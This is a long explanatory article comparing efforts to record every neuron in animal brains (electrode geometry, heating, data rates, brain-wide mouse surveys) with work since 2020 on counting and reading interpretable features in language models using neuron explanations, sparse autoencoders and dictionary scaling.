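Lithography can easily produce lines this thin, so Marblestone and colleagues doubted that volume alone would rule out recording a whole mouse brain. They called the 1% limit a first guess. The 704 microwires in Nicolelis's monkey displaced less than 0.01% of its brain, so that experiment shows little about what happens at 1%. The arrangement matters too, because a thin sheet that cut through long-range connections would do serious harm while displacing almost no tissue.

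Kaszás and colleagues make a similar calculation for one cubic millimetre of cortex, with three neurons per electrode and 50 electrodes on each shank. That volume would need 608 shanks, each no more than 4.6 micrometres across. The same number of Neuropixels shanks would fill about 85% of the tissue.

They also compare existing devices by the number of neurons destroyed for each one recorded, which they call the butcher number. They want it below 0.05. They estimate it at between about 190 and 290 for Utah arrays and similar needles in people, and at about 5 for a Neuropixels probe in an animal. These estimates are based on geometry and count every neuron in the affected volume as dead, although some may only move aside. Still, even the lowest figure in their table, 1.5 for a thin flexible probe, is 30 times their limit.

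### Getting the electrodes in

Kleinfeld, Luan and colleagues (2019), in *Can One Concurrently Record Electrical Spikes from Every Neuron*, were much more optimistic. They argued from back-of-the-envelope calculations that engineers could build rigid electrodes to record from essentially every neuron in the cortex, using existing materials that probe makers don't normally use. Their proposed needle has a diamond shaft under layers of wiring, insulation, shielding and recording sites. Partha Mitra, a co-author, pointed out that brains already pack huge numbers of signal-carrying fibres into a small space, so the idea breaks no law of physics.

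That is true, but nerve fibres grow into place, while someone has to push an electrode through tissue that is already there. Kaszás and colleagues consider insertion the fundamental obstacle. A thin rod buckles when the force on it exceeds

F = π² × E × I / L²

where E is the stiffness of the material, L is the length of the rod, and I grows with the fourth power of its radius. Marblestone and colleagues estimate that a tungsten rod with a radius of 5 micrometres and a length of 2 millimetres buckles at about a millinewton. Experimenters measured a similar force when pushing much thicker electrodes into rat cortex. Halving the radius cuts the buckling force to a sixteenth, though a thinner rod also needs less force to go in.

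Diamond is somewhat less than three times as stiff as tungsten. But the force a rod can withstand rises with the fourth power of its thickness, so a diamond rod can be only about a fifth thinner than a tungsten rod that withstands the same force. Kleinfeld and colleagues limited their claim to the cortex, and said that recording from the brainstem and spinal cord of moving animals would need better flexible electrodes.

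### Heat and data

Brain tissue can tolerate about 2 °C of warming for hours without severe damage. Marblestone and colleagues used the rate at which blood carries heat away to calculate that equipment inside a mouse's brain should give off no more than about 40 milliwatts. Short experiments could exceed this limit, because the tissue takes two or three minutes to warm up fully.

A plain wire with its amplifier outside the skull causes almost no heating. Engineers can reduce the number of wires by putting circuits in the brain, but those circuits produce heat. A modern CMOS probe uses roughly 50 microwatts per channel, so 40 milliwatts would power only 800 channels. Marblestone and colleagues estimate that implanted electronics would have to become 100 to 1,000 times more efficient to record a whole mouse brain.

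Heat limits imaging as well. Exciting every neuron a thousand times a second with the usual infrared laser pulses would put about 10 watts into the brain, 250 times the limit.

The data must also be sent out of the brain. At one bit per neuron per millisecond, a mouse brain would produce 75 billion bits a second, which Marblestone and colleagues round up to 100 billion, about the output of 870 Neuropixels probes. This estimate assumes that the equipment has already sorted the spikes. Sending the raw voltages from 7.5 million electrodes, at 10 bits a sample and 10,000 samples a second, would take 750 billion bits a second.

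Compression could reduce the data from a neuron that fires at random five times a second from 1,000 bits a second to about 45, which would bring the total for a mouse down to about 3.4 billion bits a second. But circuits must first detect and sort the spikes. If those circuits are in the brain, they use some of the 40 milliwatts, and if they are outside, the raw voltages still have to travel down the wires.

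## What larger recordings taught neuroscience

Laboratories can already sample dozens of regions of a mouse's brain, a few hundred neurons at a time, though recording every neuron may take decades. Neuroscientists have used these surveys to find which regions are involved in a task. They have had to revise several beliefs based on recording one cell at a time, but they disagree about how much this work has helped them explain how the brain works.

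### Thirty thousand neurons during a simple decision

In *Distributed coding of choice, action, and engagement across the mouse brain* (2019), Steinmetz, Zatka-Haas and colleagues trained ten mice to compare the contrast of striped patches called gratings. Each mouse sat with its front paws on a wheel, and gratings could appear on its left, its right, both sides or neither. The mouse earned water by turning the wheel to choose the higher-contrast side, or by keeping the wheel still if there was no grating. When both gratings had the same contrast, the experimenters rewarded left and right turns at random. The same picture could therefore lead to a left turn, a right turn or no turn, so the researchers could separate neural responses to the picture from activity linked to moving or to choosing a direction.

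With two or three Neuropixels probes at a time, the experimenters recorded 29,134 neurons over 39 sessions, an average of 747 per session. They could place 22,458 of them in one of 42 brain regions. They then modelled each neuron's firing rate as a sum of three parts:

f(t) = V(t − t_s) + A(t − t_m) + D × C(t − t_m)

Here t_s is when the gratings appear and t_m is when the wheel starts to move. V is the response to the gratings, A is the activity that accompanies a turn in either direction, and C is the activity that depends on the direction, with D equal to 1 for one direction and −1 for the other. A neuron counted as choice-selective only if C explained more than 2% of the variation in its activity on trials not used to fit the model.

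Every region had neurons linked to movement in general. Neurons that responded to the picture were mostly in the known visual areas. Choice-selective neurons were rare, and most regions had none. Urai and colleagues later called the choice signals widely distributed. That is fair in that the signals appeared in several distant regions, including two deep ones where the experimenters hadn't expected them.

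The main comparison of choice-selective neurons used 54 from the midbrain and 48 from the forebrain, or about one in 220 of the neurons with a known location. A random sample of 100 neurons would probably have contained none. False positives are a concern with such a rare type, since about 0.33% of neurons passed the test by chance. But false positives should be spread over all regions and favour both directions equally, whereas 53 of the 54 midbrain neurons preferred turns toward the opposite side of the body. In the forebrain, 19 of the 48 preferred turns toward the same side.

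### Visual neurons that ignore the gratings

Urai and colleagues report that only about 18% of the neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, responded to the gratings. The percentage depends heavily on what the animal sees. Another group using Neuropixels probes showed mice a larger set of stimuli and found receptive fields for up to 70% of the neurons. A receptive field is the part of the visual scene that affects a neuron, and a neuron won't respond to a grating outside it.

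Electrodes probably overestimate the share of neurons that respond to stimuli, because spike sorting favours neurons with large or frequent spikes. A calcium imaging survey of about 60,000 neurons used the same larger set of stimuli, and many neurons didn't respond to any of them.

### Fidgeting

Neuroscientists had known for years that running changes activity in a mouse's visual cortex. Musall, Kaufman and colleagues (2019) asked in *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements* whether the brain prioritizes the task when an expert animal performs it. According to Urai and colleagues, movements, including fidgets unrelated to the task, still dominated neural activity. The experimenters used software to find patterns in video of the animals instead of choosing which movements to measure, and detected hindlimb and facial movements that earlier studies had ignored.

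In another experiment published that year, neuroscientists imaged more than 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice that sat awake in the dark. The neurons stayed active in at least 100 independent patterns, some of which varied with what the mouse was doing. This activity continued when the mice saw pictures, which added patterns almost entirely separate from the existing ones. The same team released recordings from eight probes at once in three mice in *Eight-probe Neuropixels recordings during spontaneous behaviors* (Steinmetz, Pachitariu and colleagues, 2019), and found signals related to behaviour across the forebrain.

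*Analysis methods for large-scale neuronal recordings* (2024), a later review by team members Stringer and Pachitariu, reports that facial movements can predict about 55% of the explainable variation in neural activity in the upper layers of the cortex. "Explainable" excludes the variability of individual neurons, so this doesn't mean that movement accounts for half of all spikes. Predictions improved as experimenters recorded more neurons simultaneously, up to about 10,000.

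This complicates studies of decision-making, because animals often move while they decide. A neuron that fires increasingly fast before a choice may seem to be adding up evidence when it is following a twitch of the whiskers. Recordings alone also can't show whether such a neuron causes the movement, receives a copy of the command to move, or responds to the sensation of moving. Steinmetz and colleagues could rule out a response to the sensation of turning the wheel, because they analysed activity from before the wheel moved.

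### The brain-wide map

The International Brain Laboratory's survey, which Meshulam and colleagues described in 2025, used a similar task on a much larger scale. A single grating appeared on the left or right, and the mouse turned the wheel to bring it to the centre. In blocks of 20 to 100 trials, the grating appeared on one side 80% of the time, so a mouse could guess better by learning which side was currently more likely. On trials with no visible grating, the mice were right 58.7% of the time.

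| | Steinmetz and colleagues | Brain-wide map |
|---|---|---|
| Mice | 10 | 139 |
| Probe insertions | 92 | 699 |
| Neurons | 29,134 | 75,708 |
| Neurons per insertion | 317 | 108 |
| Regions in the main analysis | 42 | 201 |

The lower yield per insertion probably owes a lot to the map's strict rules for accepting a unit.

In the first tenth of a second after the grating appeared, only 0.5% of neurons distinguished a grating on the left from one on the right, after the researchers controlled for the mouse's choice and the current block. Even in the visual cortex, at most about 10% did. In the tenth of a second before the wheel moved, 4% of neurons distinguished a left turn from a right one. At 108 neurons per insertion, a probe would record an average of about four choice neurons per insertion and perhaps one stimulus neuron every two insertions.

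The largest shares of choice neurons were in the hindbrain, cerebellum, midbrain and thalamus. Steinmetz and colleagues had not recorded from the cerebellum or the hindbrain, which partly explains why their map of choice was more restricted. Meshulam and colleagues conclude that their data rule out a model in which only a limited set of brain systems produces the behaviour. They could not tell whether the regions contribute differently to the decision.

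Signals related to movement were again widespread. The researchers could decode the wheel's speed from neural activity in 163 of the 201 regions. *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* (2024) recorded 15,406 units in 51 regions of mice that licked in response to a moving pattern, and likewise found neurons linked to licking throughout the brain.

Responses to reward were just as widespread in the map, but the researchers doubt that all of them represent the reward itself. The mice licked up their water rewards, and as they did, activity in many regions oscillated about ten times a second, in step with the licking. Separating the effects of reward from those of movement would require an experiment in which the animal gets a reward without moving, or makes the same movements for a reward it no longer wants.

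In most regions, more than half of the recorded neurons changed their firing with some aspect of the task, but the task accounted for only a small part of each neuron's activity, and most of that activity remains unexplained.

### What required recording neurons together

Most of these results required recording many neurons, but not simultaneously. One analysis in the brain-wide map pooled neurons from different mice and sessions as if they had been recorded together.

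In practice, though, recording 75,708 neurons one by one would take about 13 years at half an hour per neuron and eight hours every day.

Other findings could only have come from neurons recorded together. Steinmetz and colleagues could predict whether a mouse would respond on a given trial from activity before the gratings appeared. They first measured how each neuron's firing differed between the task and a later period in which the mouse saw the same pictures but couldn't earn a reward. They used these differences as weights:

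E = Σ wₙ × fₙ

where fₙ is neuron n's firing rate just before the trial and wₙ is its weight. A high E meant that the mouse was more likely to turn the wheel. Pupil size, visible movements and the previous reward did not fully explain the effect.

The calculation used an average of 319 neurons per session. Suppose each neuron's firing rate differs between the two kinds of trial by only a tenth of its random variation. One neuron is then almost useless for predicting a single trial. But if the variation is independent across neurons, 319 neurons together give a difference about 1.8 times the remaining noise (0.1 × √319). Neurons recorded on different days can't be combined this way.

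Hippocampal replay is an even clearer case, because it happens at moments the experimenter neither chooses nor knows in advance, so she has no event she can use to line up cells from separate recordings. The same is true of sleep. Stringer and Pachitariu describe recordings of grid cells in which the combined patterns of activity kept the same structure whether the rat was awake or asleep. A sleeping rat isn't moving through a room, so the structure probably comes from the connections between the cells rather than from what the rat senses.

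Urai and colleagues describe slow drifts in monkeys' neural activity, shared between a visual area and the prefrontal cortex, that predicted how impulsive the animal would be. Some neurons drifted up and others down, so averaging them would have hidden the effect. In a leech, experimenters recorded about 150 neurons and found a combination that predicted, earlier than any single neuron could, whether the animal would swim or crawl. Stimulating one of the neurons that contributed strongly to this combination made crawling more likely.

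Physicists have used simultaneous recordings to build models of whole groups of neurons. Meshulam and Bialek review models in which the probability of a pattern of active and silent neurons is

P(σ) ∝ exp(Σᵢ hᵢσᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ)

Here σᵢ is 1 if neuron i is active and 0 if it is silent. The researchers choose the values of h and J so that the model matches how often each neuron is active and how strongly each pair is correlated. The model then predicts quantities it was not fitted to, such as how often three neurons are active together, in some cases very accurately. Meshulam and Bialek still think it is too soon to claim a theory of the brain.

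### When the task sets the limit

If the activity of two neurons always rises and falls together, one number can describe both. Similarly, if 20 numbers can describe most of the activity of 100 neurons, researchers say that the activity has about 20 dimensions. The Simons Foundation's *The Dimension Question* (2017) describes how Byron Yu and his colleagues looked for these dimensions in the activity of 80 neurons from the visual cortex of monkeys. Parts of the data gave much the same dimensions as the whole, and simulations of larger networks suggested that 80 neurons were enough to find the main dimensions.

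Surya Ganguli, a theoretician at Stanford University, and his colleague Peiran Gao argued that small numbers like this may come from the experiment. In simplified form, the number of dimensions D in a recording of N neurons can be no larger than about

D ≤ min(N, L₁/λ₁ × L₂/λ₂ × …)

where each L is the range of something that varies in the task, and λ is how far it has to change before the neural activity looks clearly different. Suppose that a monkey reaches in any direction over 360 degrees, and each reach lasts 600 milliseconds. If activity changes noticeably only every 60 degrees and every 100 milliseconds, there can be at most about 6 × 6, or 36, dimensions. Recording 5,000 neurons instead of 50 would not reveal more.

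Ganguli's group tested the theory on 109 neurons recorded while a monkey reached for a single target. The theory correctly predicted how accurate the analysis would be with fewer neurons and trials. This supports the theory for simple movements, for which it predicts that recording more neurons will help least. Ganguli advised using large recordings to study more complicated tasks.

Pachitariu and others followed this advice by recording 10,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex while the animals looked at about 3,000 natural scenes. They initially estimated that about 1,000 dimensions were needed to capture 95% of the variation caused by the pictures. The standard model of visual neurons, based on simple properties such as the angle of an edge, would give about 30. The larger recording showed something new only because the experimenters also changed the stimuli.

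There may be no exact number of dimensions. Stringer and Pachitariu report that the variance in each successive dimension falls off as a power law, with no clear point where the signal ends. If it fell in proportion to 1/n, dimensions 101 to 200 together would hold about as much variance as dimensions 11 to 20. Each doubling of the number of dimensions would then add roughly the same amount of variance, much like the logarithmic returns that Stevenson and Kording found. By contrast, the activity of cells in the rat's entorhinal cortex, where grid cells are found, seems to have six dimensions whatever the animal does.

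### More data, and what to ask of it

Stringer and Pachitariu call the main obstacle conceptual, because it isn't obvious what neuroscientists can learn from a large recording that they couldn't learn from a smaller one. They point out that in many analyses the information keeps increasing as neurons are added beyond 10,000. But if researchers can decode almost anything from enough neurons, they learn little about what a brain area is for by decoding something from it.

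Large datasets also make it easier to find patterns that aren't there. An analyst who sorts thousands of neurons by how soon they fire after a sound will see a neat sequence even if the timing is random, because the sorting created it. A real sequence should appear in the same order in other trials, but Stringer and Pachitariu say that few studies check. Slow trends cause a similar problem. If a mouse gradually slows down while a probe gradually shifts in its brain, its speed and the recorded activity will be correlated even if those neurons have nothing to do with speed. To guard against this when decoding wheel speed, the brain-wide map also tested how well the same neural activity could decode wheel movements from other sessions, and counted only the accuracy above that baseline.

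Chen and Pesaran (2021), in *Improving scalability in systems neuroscience*, argue that more data can slow discovery. When the number of neurons and the complexity of behaviour grow but the number of trials doesn't, the data become too sparse to establish how neural activity relates to behaviour. The experimenter then has to simplify, record for longer or spend more time on analysis, any of which delays the next experiment. Chen and Pesaran recommend analysing data during the experiment and using the results to choose the next stimulus.

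### A processor with nothing hidden

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether perfect data would be enough to understand a processor. Kording had co-written the 2011 survey of neuron counts. They ran three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) on a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor with about 3,500 transistors. They could record every transistor at every moment, and they already knew how the processor worked, so they could check their conclusions.

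They then treated the transistors as neurons, removing them one at a time, and found some that only one of the games needed. These transistors carry out basic operations that a particular game happens to rely on, but a neuroscientist might have concluded that some were specialised for Donkey Kong. Some transistors also switched on and off in step with the brightness of the screen, although they had no direct role in producing it. Dimensionality reduction did pick out a few real signals, such as the processor's clock. But no one could have learned from the results that the processor fetches instructions and carries them out in order, or how its parts work together to do so.

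The simplest objection is that brains and processors are built differently. An early processor has very little redundancy, so losing one transistor can stop it, while a brain can lose neurons without obvious harm. Neighbouring neurons also often do similar work, so averaging over them makes more sense than averaging over transistors. Some methods that fail on a chip may therefore work on a brain.

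A more serious objection is that the experiment was weak, because three games are a poor set of behaviours and Jonas and Kording didn't design inputs to test particular ideas, as a good experimenter would. By Ganguli's argument, no number of recorded transistors could have made up for that. But the objection is consistent with the point most relevant to neuron counts, which is that Jonas and Kording already had all the data and needed better experiments and ideas.

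### What the surveys corrected

Urai and colleagues say that recording many neurons won't be enough to understand the brain, even with a map of its wiring and detailed measurements of behaviour. Researchers may also need to know the strength of every connection, and neuron recordings leave out other signals, such as those from glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Researchers can already image most neurons in small transparent animals such as the worm *C. elegans*, yet much of the activity remains unexplained.

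Defenders of large recordings argue that the earlier evidence was biased. When experimenters could record only one or a few neurons at a time, they picked responsive ones, and theorists based their models of the brain on those cells. Surveys that place probes on a fixed grid avoid this selection bias, although spike sorting still introduces its own. These surveys showed that few neurons respond to a given stimulus, that much neural activity accompanies movement, and that choice signals extend into the hindbrain.

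Experimenters also used to choose which brain regions to study based on earlier recordings. Meshulam and colleagues note that some of these regions turned out to be dispensable, since silencing them had little effect on behaviour. Experimenters have to intervene to check this, but without surveying many regions it is hard to know where else to look.

So far, the surveys have been much better at correcting beliefs about where signals are than at explaining what the brain does with them. Urai and colleagues describe a case in fruit flies where researchers got closer to an explanation. Recordings had identified neurons that track the direction a fly is heading. A wiring diagram then showed a precise offset in the connections between two types of cell, and from this researchers worked out how the circuit could convert directions relative to the fly's body into directions relative to the outside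 world.

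## How many features can be read in a language model, 2020 to 2026

Researchers who study language models start with data as complete as Jonas and Kording had for their processor. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token, every artificial neuron in a layer turns the numbers it receives into one number, its activation. Anyone with the model's weights, the numbers set during training, can run it on a text and save every activation exactly. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons, so a text of 100 tokens gives about 31 million activations.

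A researcher can read a language model's activations directly, without inserting a probe or using software to infer which neuron each one came from. She can also run the same text again and get the same values, or change one activation and see how the output changes. The difficulty is finding meaningful units and working out what they mean. Companies also often keep the weights of their strongest models secret, which prevents outsiders from studying them this way. For example, only Anthropic's staff can do this with its Claude models.

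### Labelling every neuron

In 2020 researchers were studying image-recognition models one neuron at a time, looking at the pictures that activated each neuron most strongly. Language models have too many neurons for people to do this by hand, so OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain them. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) came with GPT-4's explanations of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL.

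GPT-4 first read passages of text marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation, such as "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". It then used only the explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would activate on each token in other passages. The closer the predictions were to the real activations, the higher the explanation scored. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on the neuron's activations on them.

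GPT-4's explanations were still worse than people's. The method also worked less well on larger models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) proposed a stricter test. An explanation passes only if the neuron responds to every text about the stated concept and to no other text, and if changing the neuron's activation changes how the model handles that concept.

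### Why one neuron has several meanings

Many neurons don't have a single meaning for GPT-4 to find. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They also trained a very small language model, with one layer of 512 neurons, and found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

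The usual explanation is superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a way for a network to represent more features than it has neurons. Each feature corresponds to a direction, which is a pattern of activity across many neurons, so every neuron takes part in many features.

A layer of 512 neurons can represent far more than 512 features because, although only 512 directions can be exactly at right angles to one another, vastly more can be nearly so. Two directions chosen at random overlap by about 1/√512, or 4.4%, so an active feature adds a false signal of about that fraction of its strength to any other feature. If ten unrelated features are active, the false signals add up to about 14%, since random errors grow with the square root of their number. With 500 active features they reach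 99%, which would drown out a real feature of the same strength. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at a time. That is plausible for language, since features for subjects like DNA or for Arabic text would rarely be active.

Bricken and colleagues tried to avoid superposition by training models in which very few neurons were active at once, but the neurons still had several meanings. They explain this with a model that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. Four contexts, A to D, are equally common, and a different token follows each. The model's loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model can give the correct token a probability of 1 in that context but only ⅓ in the other three, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the probability is ½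 in every context, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training reduces the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings.

One feature in the small language model responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training text but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The feature's direction has a weight of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons. Someone who studied the model neuron by neuron would have missed the feature, because only one neuron had any Arabic among the 20 texts that activated it most, and it had just one Arabic example.

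Spike sorting separates a similar mixture, which Kilosort4 models as a sum of a few spike templates. A sparse autoencoder models activations in much the same way, but it has to learn its templates without prior information about what kind of object produced the mixture.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the saved activations of a language model. It first converts an activation pattern **x** into a list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild **x** from that list. The first step is the encoder:

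fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·**x** + bᵢ)

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i, and the weights wᵢ and the constant bᵢ are learned. The second step is the decoder, which adds up the directions dᵢ of the active features, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant:

**x̂** = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts all these numbers over billions of examples to reduce the loss:

loss = |**x** − **x̂**|² + λ × Σ fᵢ

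The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which makes it costly to use many features, and λ sets how costly. (Some versions also multiply each fᵢ by the length of its direction, so that the autoencoder can't escape the penalty with tiny activations and very long directions.)

Suppose a layer has only two neurons and the autoencoder has learned three features. The names and numbers are invented, and the constant c is zero.

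| Feature | Direction | Encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Legal language | (1, 0) | max(0, x₁ − x₂) |
| French | (0, 1) | max(0, x₂ − 1.5x₁) |
| Cooking | (0.6, 0.8) | max(0, 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 9) |

A recipe produces the activations (3, 4). Reading each neuron separately would suggest a mixture of legal language and French. The encoder gives 0 for legal language, 0 for French and 5 for cooking, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). With λ at 0.1, the loss is 0.5. Values of 3 for legal language and 4 for French would rebuild the activations equally well, but with a loss of 0.7, so training favours using cooking alone.

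A contract in French could also produce (3, 4), and this autoencoder would label it as cooking. The sparsity penalty is based on the assumption that one strong feature is a more likely explanation than two features that happen to occur together. A real layer has thousands of numbers instead of two, so exact coincidences like this should be rare, but the method still relies on that assumption.

The penalty also makes the activations slightly too low. If the cooking feature had an activation of 4.95 instead of 5, the error would rise to 0.0025 but the penalty would drop to 0.495, for a lower total loss of 0.4975. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest activations at each token. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) gives each feature its own threshold, sets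 activations below it to zero, and penalises the number of active features instead of their strength.

Nobody tells the autoencoder which features to look for, so it produces directions without names. Researchers work out afterwards what activates each one.

### From thousands of features to millions

Researchers call the full set of directions a dictionary. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on their one-layer model, and mostly analyzed one with 4,096. It was unclear whether the method would work on a model that people actually used.

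In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic) described three dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. Fewer than 300 features were active at a typical token. One feature responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the dictionary was trained only on text. Others responded to sarcasm, errors in code or deception. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into the deception features, since a model can represent lying without lying itself.

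The larger dictionaries were useful because the rarer a concept is in the training text, the larger a dictionary generally has to be to contain a feature for that concept.

In June 2024 Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. That August, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind released more than 400 dictionaries for the company's Gemma 2 models, whose weights are public, so outside researchers could use the dictionaries.

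| Date | Source | Model | What was counted | Most in one set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-2 XL | Neurons in all layers | 307,200 |
| October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues | One-layer model | Features in its 512 neurons | 131,072 |
| May 2024 | Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | Features in the middle layer | 33,554,432 |
| June 2024 | Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | Features in one late layer | 16 million |
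| August 2024 | Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 | Features at each of many places | 1,048,576 |

The largest dictionary grew 256-fold between October 2023 and May 2024, which is eight doublings in seven and a half months, or one every 29 days. But researchers choose the number of features in a dictionary before they train it. If Bricken and colleagues had stopped at the 4,096 features they mostly studied, the growth would have been thirteen doublings, one every 18 days, and nobody would have understood either model any differently. The number of features in a dictionary is closer to the number of sites on a probe than to the number of neurons the probe records, and many features in the largest dictionary never became active in testing.

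Claude 3 Sonnet is also much larger than the one-layer model and probably has far more features to find, so part of the increase came from the change of model, much as Nicolelis and colleagues could implant more wires in a monkey than in a rat.

Gemma Scope's more than 30 million features are not directly comparable with the similar count for Claude 3 Sonnet, because the Gemma Scope total covers several models, with dictionaries at up to three places in each layer. In the 42-layer model alone, one dictionary of 131,072 features at each of these places adds up to 16.5 million. Lieberum and colleagues say that many features probably overlap, because the same information can pass through successive layers. The total may therefore count similar features more than once, just as a neuron count summed over many sessions can include the same neuron more than once.

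### After the 34 million

The rapid growth did not continue. Both later dictionaries in the table are smaller than Anthropic's. If dictionary size had kept doubling every 29 days, it would have reached about 4.5 quadrillion features by July 2026.

Researchers instead covered more layers and began to study how features affect one another. In March 2025 Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, Anthropic traced how the model reasons through steps it does not write down, plans rhymes and handles several languages. Researchers need features in many layers to follow how one affects the next, so a huge dictionary for a single layer is less useful for this work.

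Google took the same approach in its next release, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which includes dictionaries trained on every layer of five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters (learned numbers). The release also includes transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict the output of part of the model from its input, and some tools that span several layers.

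Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the whole collection has over a trillion parameters. A feature needs one encoder weight and one decoder weight for each number in the activation pattern, so a pattern of 4,000 numbers takes about 8,000 parameters per feature. At that rate, a trillion parameters would be enough for roughly 125 million features. This estimate is rough because the patterns differ in length between models and the multi-layer tools need more parameters per feature. It also does not show how many different features there are. Researchers were still using these dictionaries in May 2026, for example in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

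### What a dictionary costs

The computation needed to train an autoencoder rises with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, and autoencoders with more features also need more steps. Gao and colleagues found that for GPT-4, the number of tokens needed before reconstruction stopped improving grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of features. An autoencoder with ten times as many features therefore needs about 4.5 times as many tokens and 45 times as much computation. One with 256 times as many features needs about 9,400 times as much computation.

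Gao and colleagues point out that this relationship can't hold forever, because each feature would eventually get almost no training data. They used 40 billion tokens for 16 million features, or 2,500 tokens per feature, whereas Bricken and colleagues used about 61,000 per feature for their largest dictionary. Researchers can save money by stopping training early, but the reconstruction is worse. Gao and colleagues also found that a larger language model needs a larger dictionary to reach the same reconstruction error, so 16 million features reconstruct GPT-4's activations less accurately than they would a small model's.

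Lieberum and colleagues report that they could train a dictionary of 131,072 features on 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds, using eight of Google's specialised chips. At that rate, eight billion tokens would take about 24 hours. A single dictionary therefore needs little computation, but the 42-layer model alone had 126 of this size, and the team trained several versions of each with different levels of sparsity. The whole project used more than a fifth as much computation as training GPT-3.

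Storage was a large expense too. The activations for eight billion tokens at one place in that model fill about 110 terabytes, and the project saved about 22 petabytes (22,000 terabytes) in all. Lieberum and colleagues saved the activations instead of recomputing them for each autoencoder because they calculated that storing them for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than running the language model over the text again. The disks also have to be fast, since a single autoencoder can use more than a gigabyte of activations every second. Gemma Scope 2 took about 110 petabytes of storage, which the spike signals from one Neuropixels probe would fill in about 240 years.

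After training, someone has to find out what the features mean. A person who spent a minute on each of Claude 3 Sonnet's 34 million features would need about 280 working years.

Researchers therefore also use language models to check feature descriptions. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well a feature's description matched the texts that activated it, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. This method is good for detecting features that also respond to unrelated text, but it can't reveal a description that is too broad, because the rater sees only texts that activate the feature.

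Gao and colleagues describe a problem with the scoring method that OpenAI had used for neurons. One feature became active at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every use of "stop" still got a high score. The explanation had good recall, since it covered nearly all the cases in which the feature was active, but poor precision, since it also covered many in which the feature was inactive. The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their features become more specific. Measuring precision with GPT-4 was extremely expensive, so they tried a much cheaper program that writes explanations without a language model. It shortens a text to the last few tokens that still activate the feature, checks which of those tokens it can replace without losing the effect, and combines the results into a pattern. This works well for a feature that responds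 to a fixed phrase, but a pattern of this kind can't describe an abstract idea such as deception.

### Reading words instead of features

In July 2026 Anthropic published a method that doesn't require training a dictionary. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for directions that correspond to words the model is ready to use, even if it doesn't write them. They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5.

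They took 1,000 prompts and calculated how a tiny change to the activations in one layer would affect the model's final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. Averaging these effects gives a table of numbers J for each layer. To read an activation pattern **h**, they calculate

scores = U × J × **h**

where U is the part of the model that turns its final layer into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that this activation pattern tends, on average, to make the model produce sooner or later. When the researchers asked the model to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits, the word "orange" came out on top in several layers, although it appeared in neither the prompt nor the copied sentence.

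Each token in the vocabulary has one direction per layer, so the vocabulary size determines the number of directions in each layer, and each direction is labeled with its token. The method only covers concepts that fit in a single token, which excludes many important ones, though the researchers have ways to extend it to phrases.

Gurnee and colleagues count how many of these directions are in use at once. They add directions one at a time to rebuild an activation pattern and stop when the next one helps no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, the typical count is about 25. Those directions never explain more than 10% of the variation in the activations.

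That small part affects what the model can report. In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split each item's activity into a component that the word directions can express, which typically held 6 to 7% of the variation, and a remainder with about 93%. Before the model answered, they swapped one of these parts for the corresponding part of another item. Swapping the small component put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, scaled to the same strength, did so in 5%.

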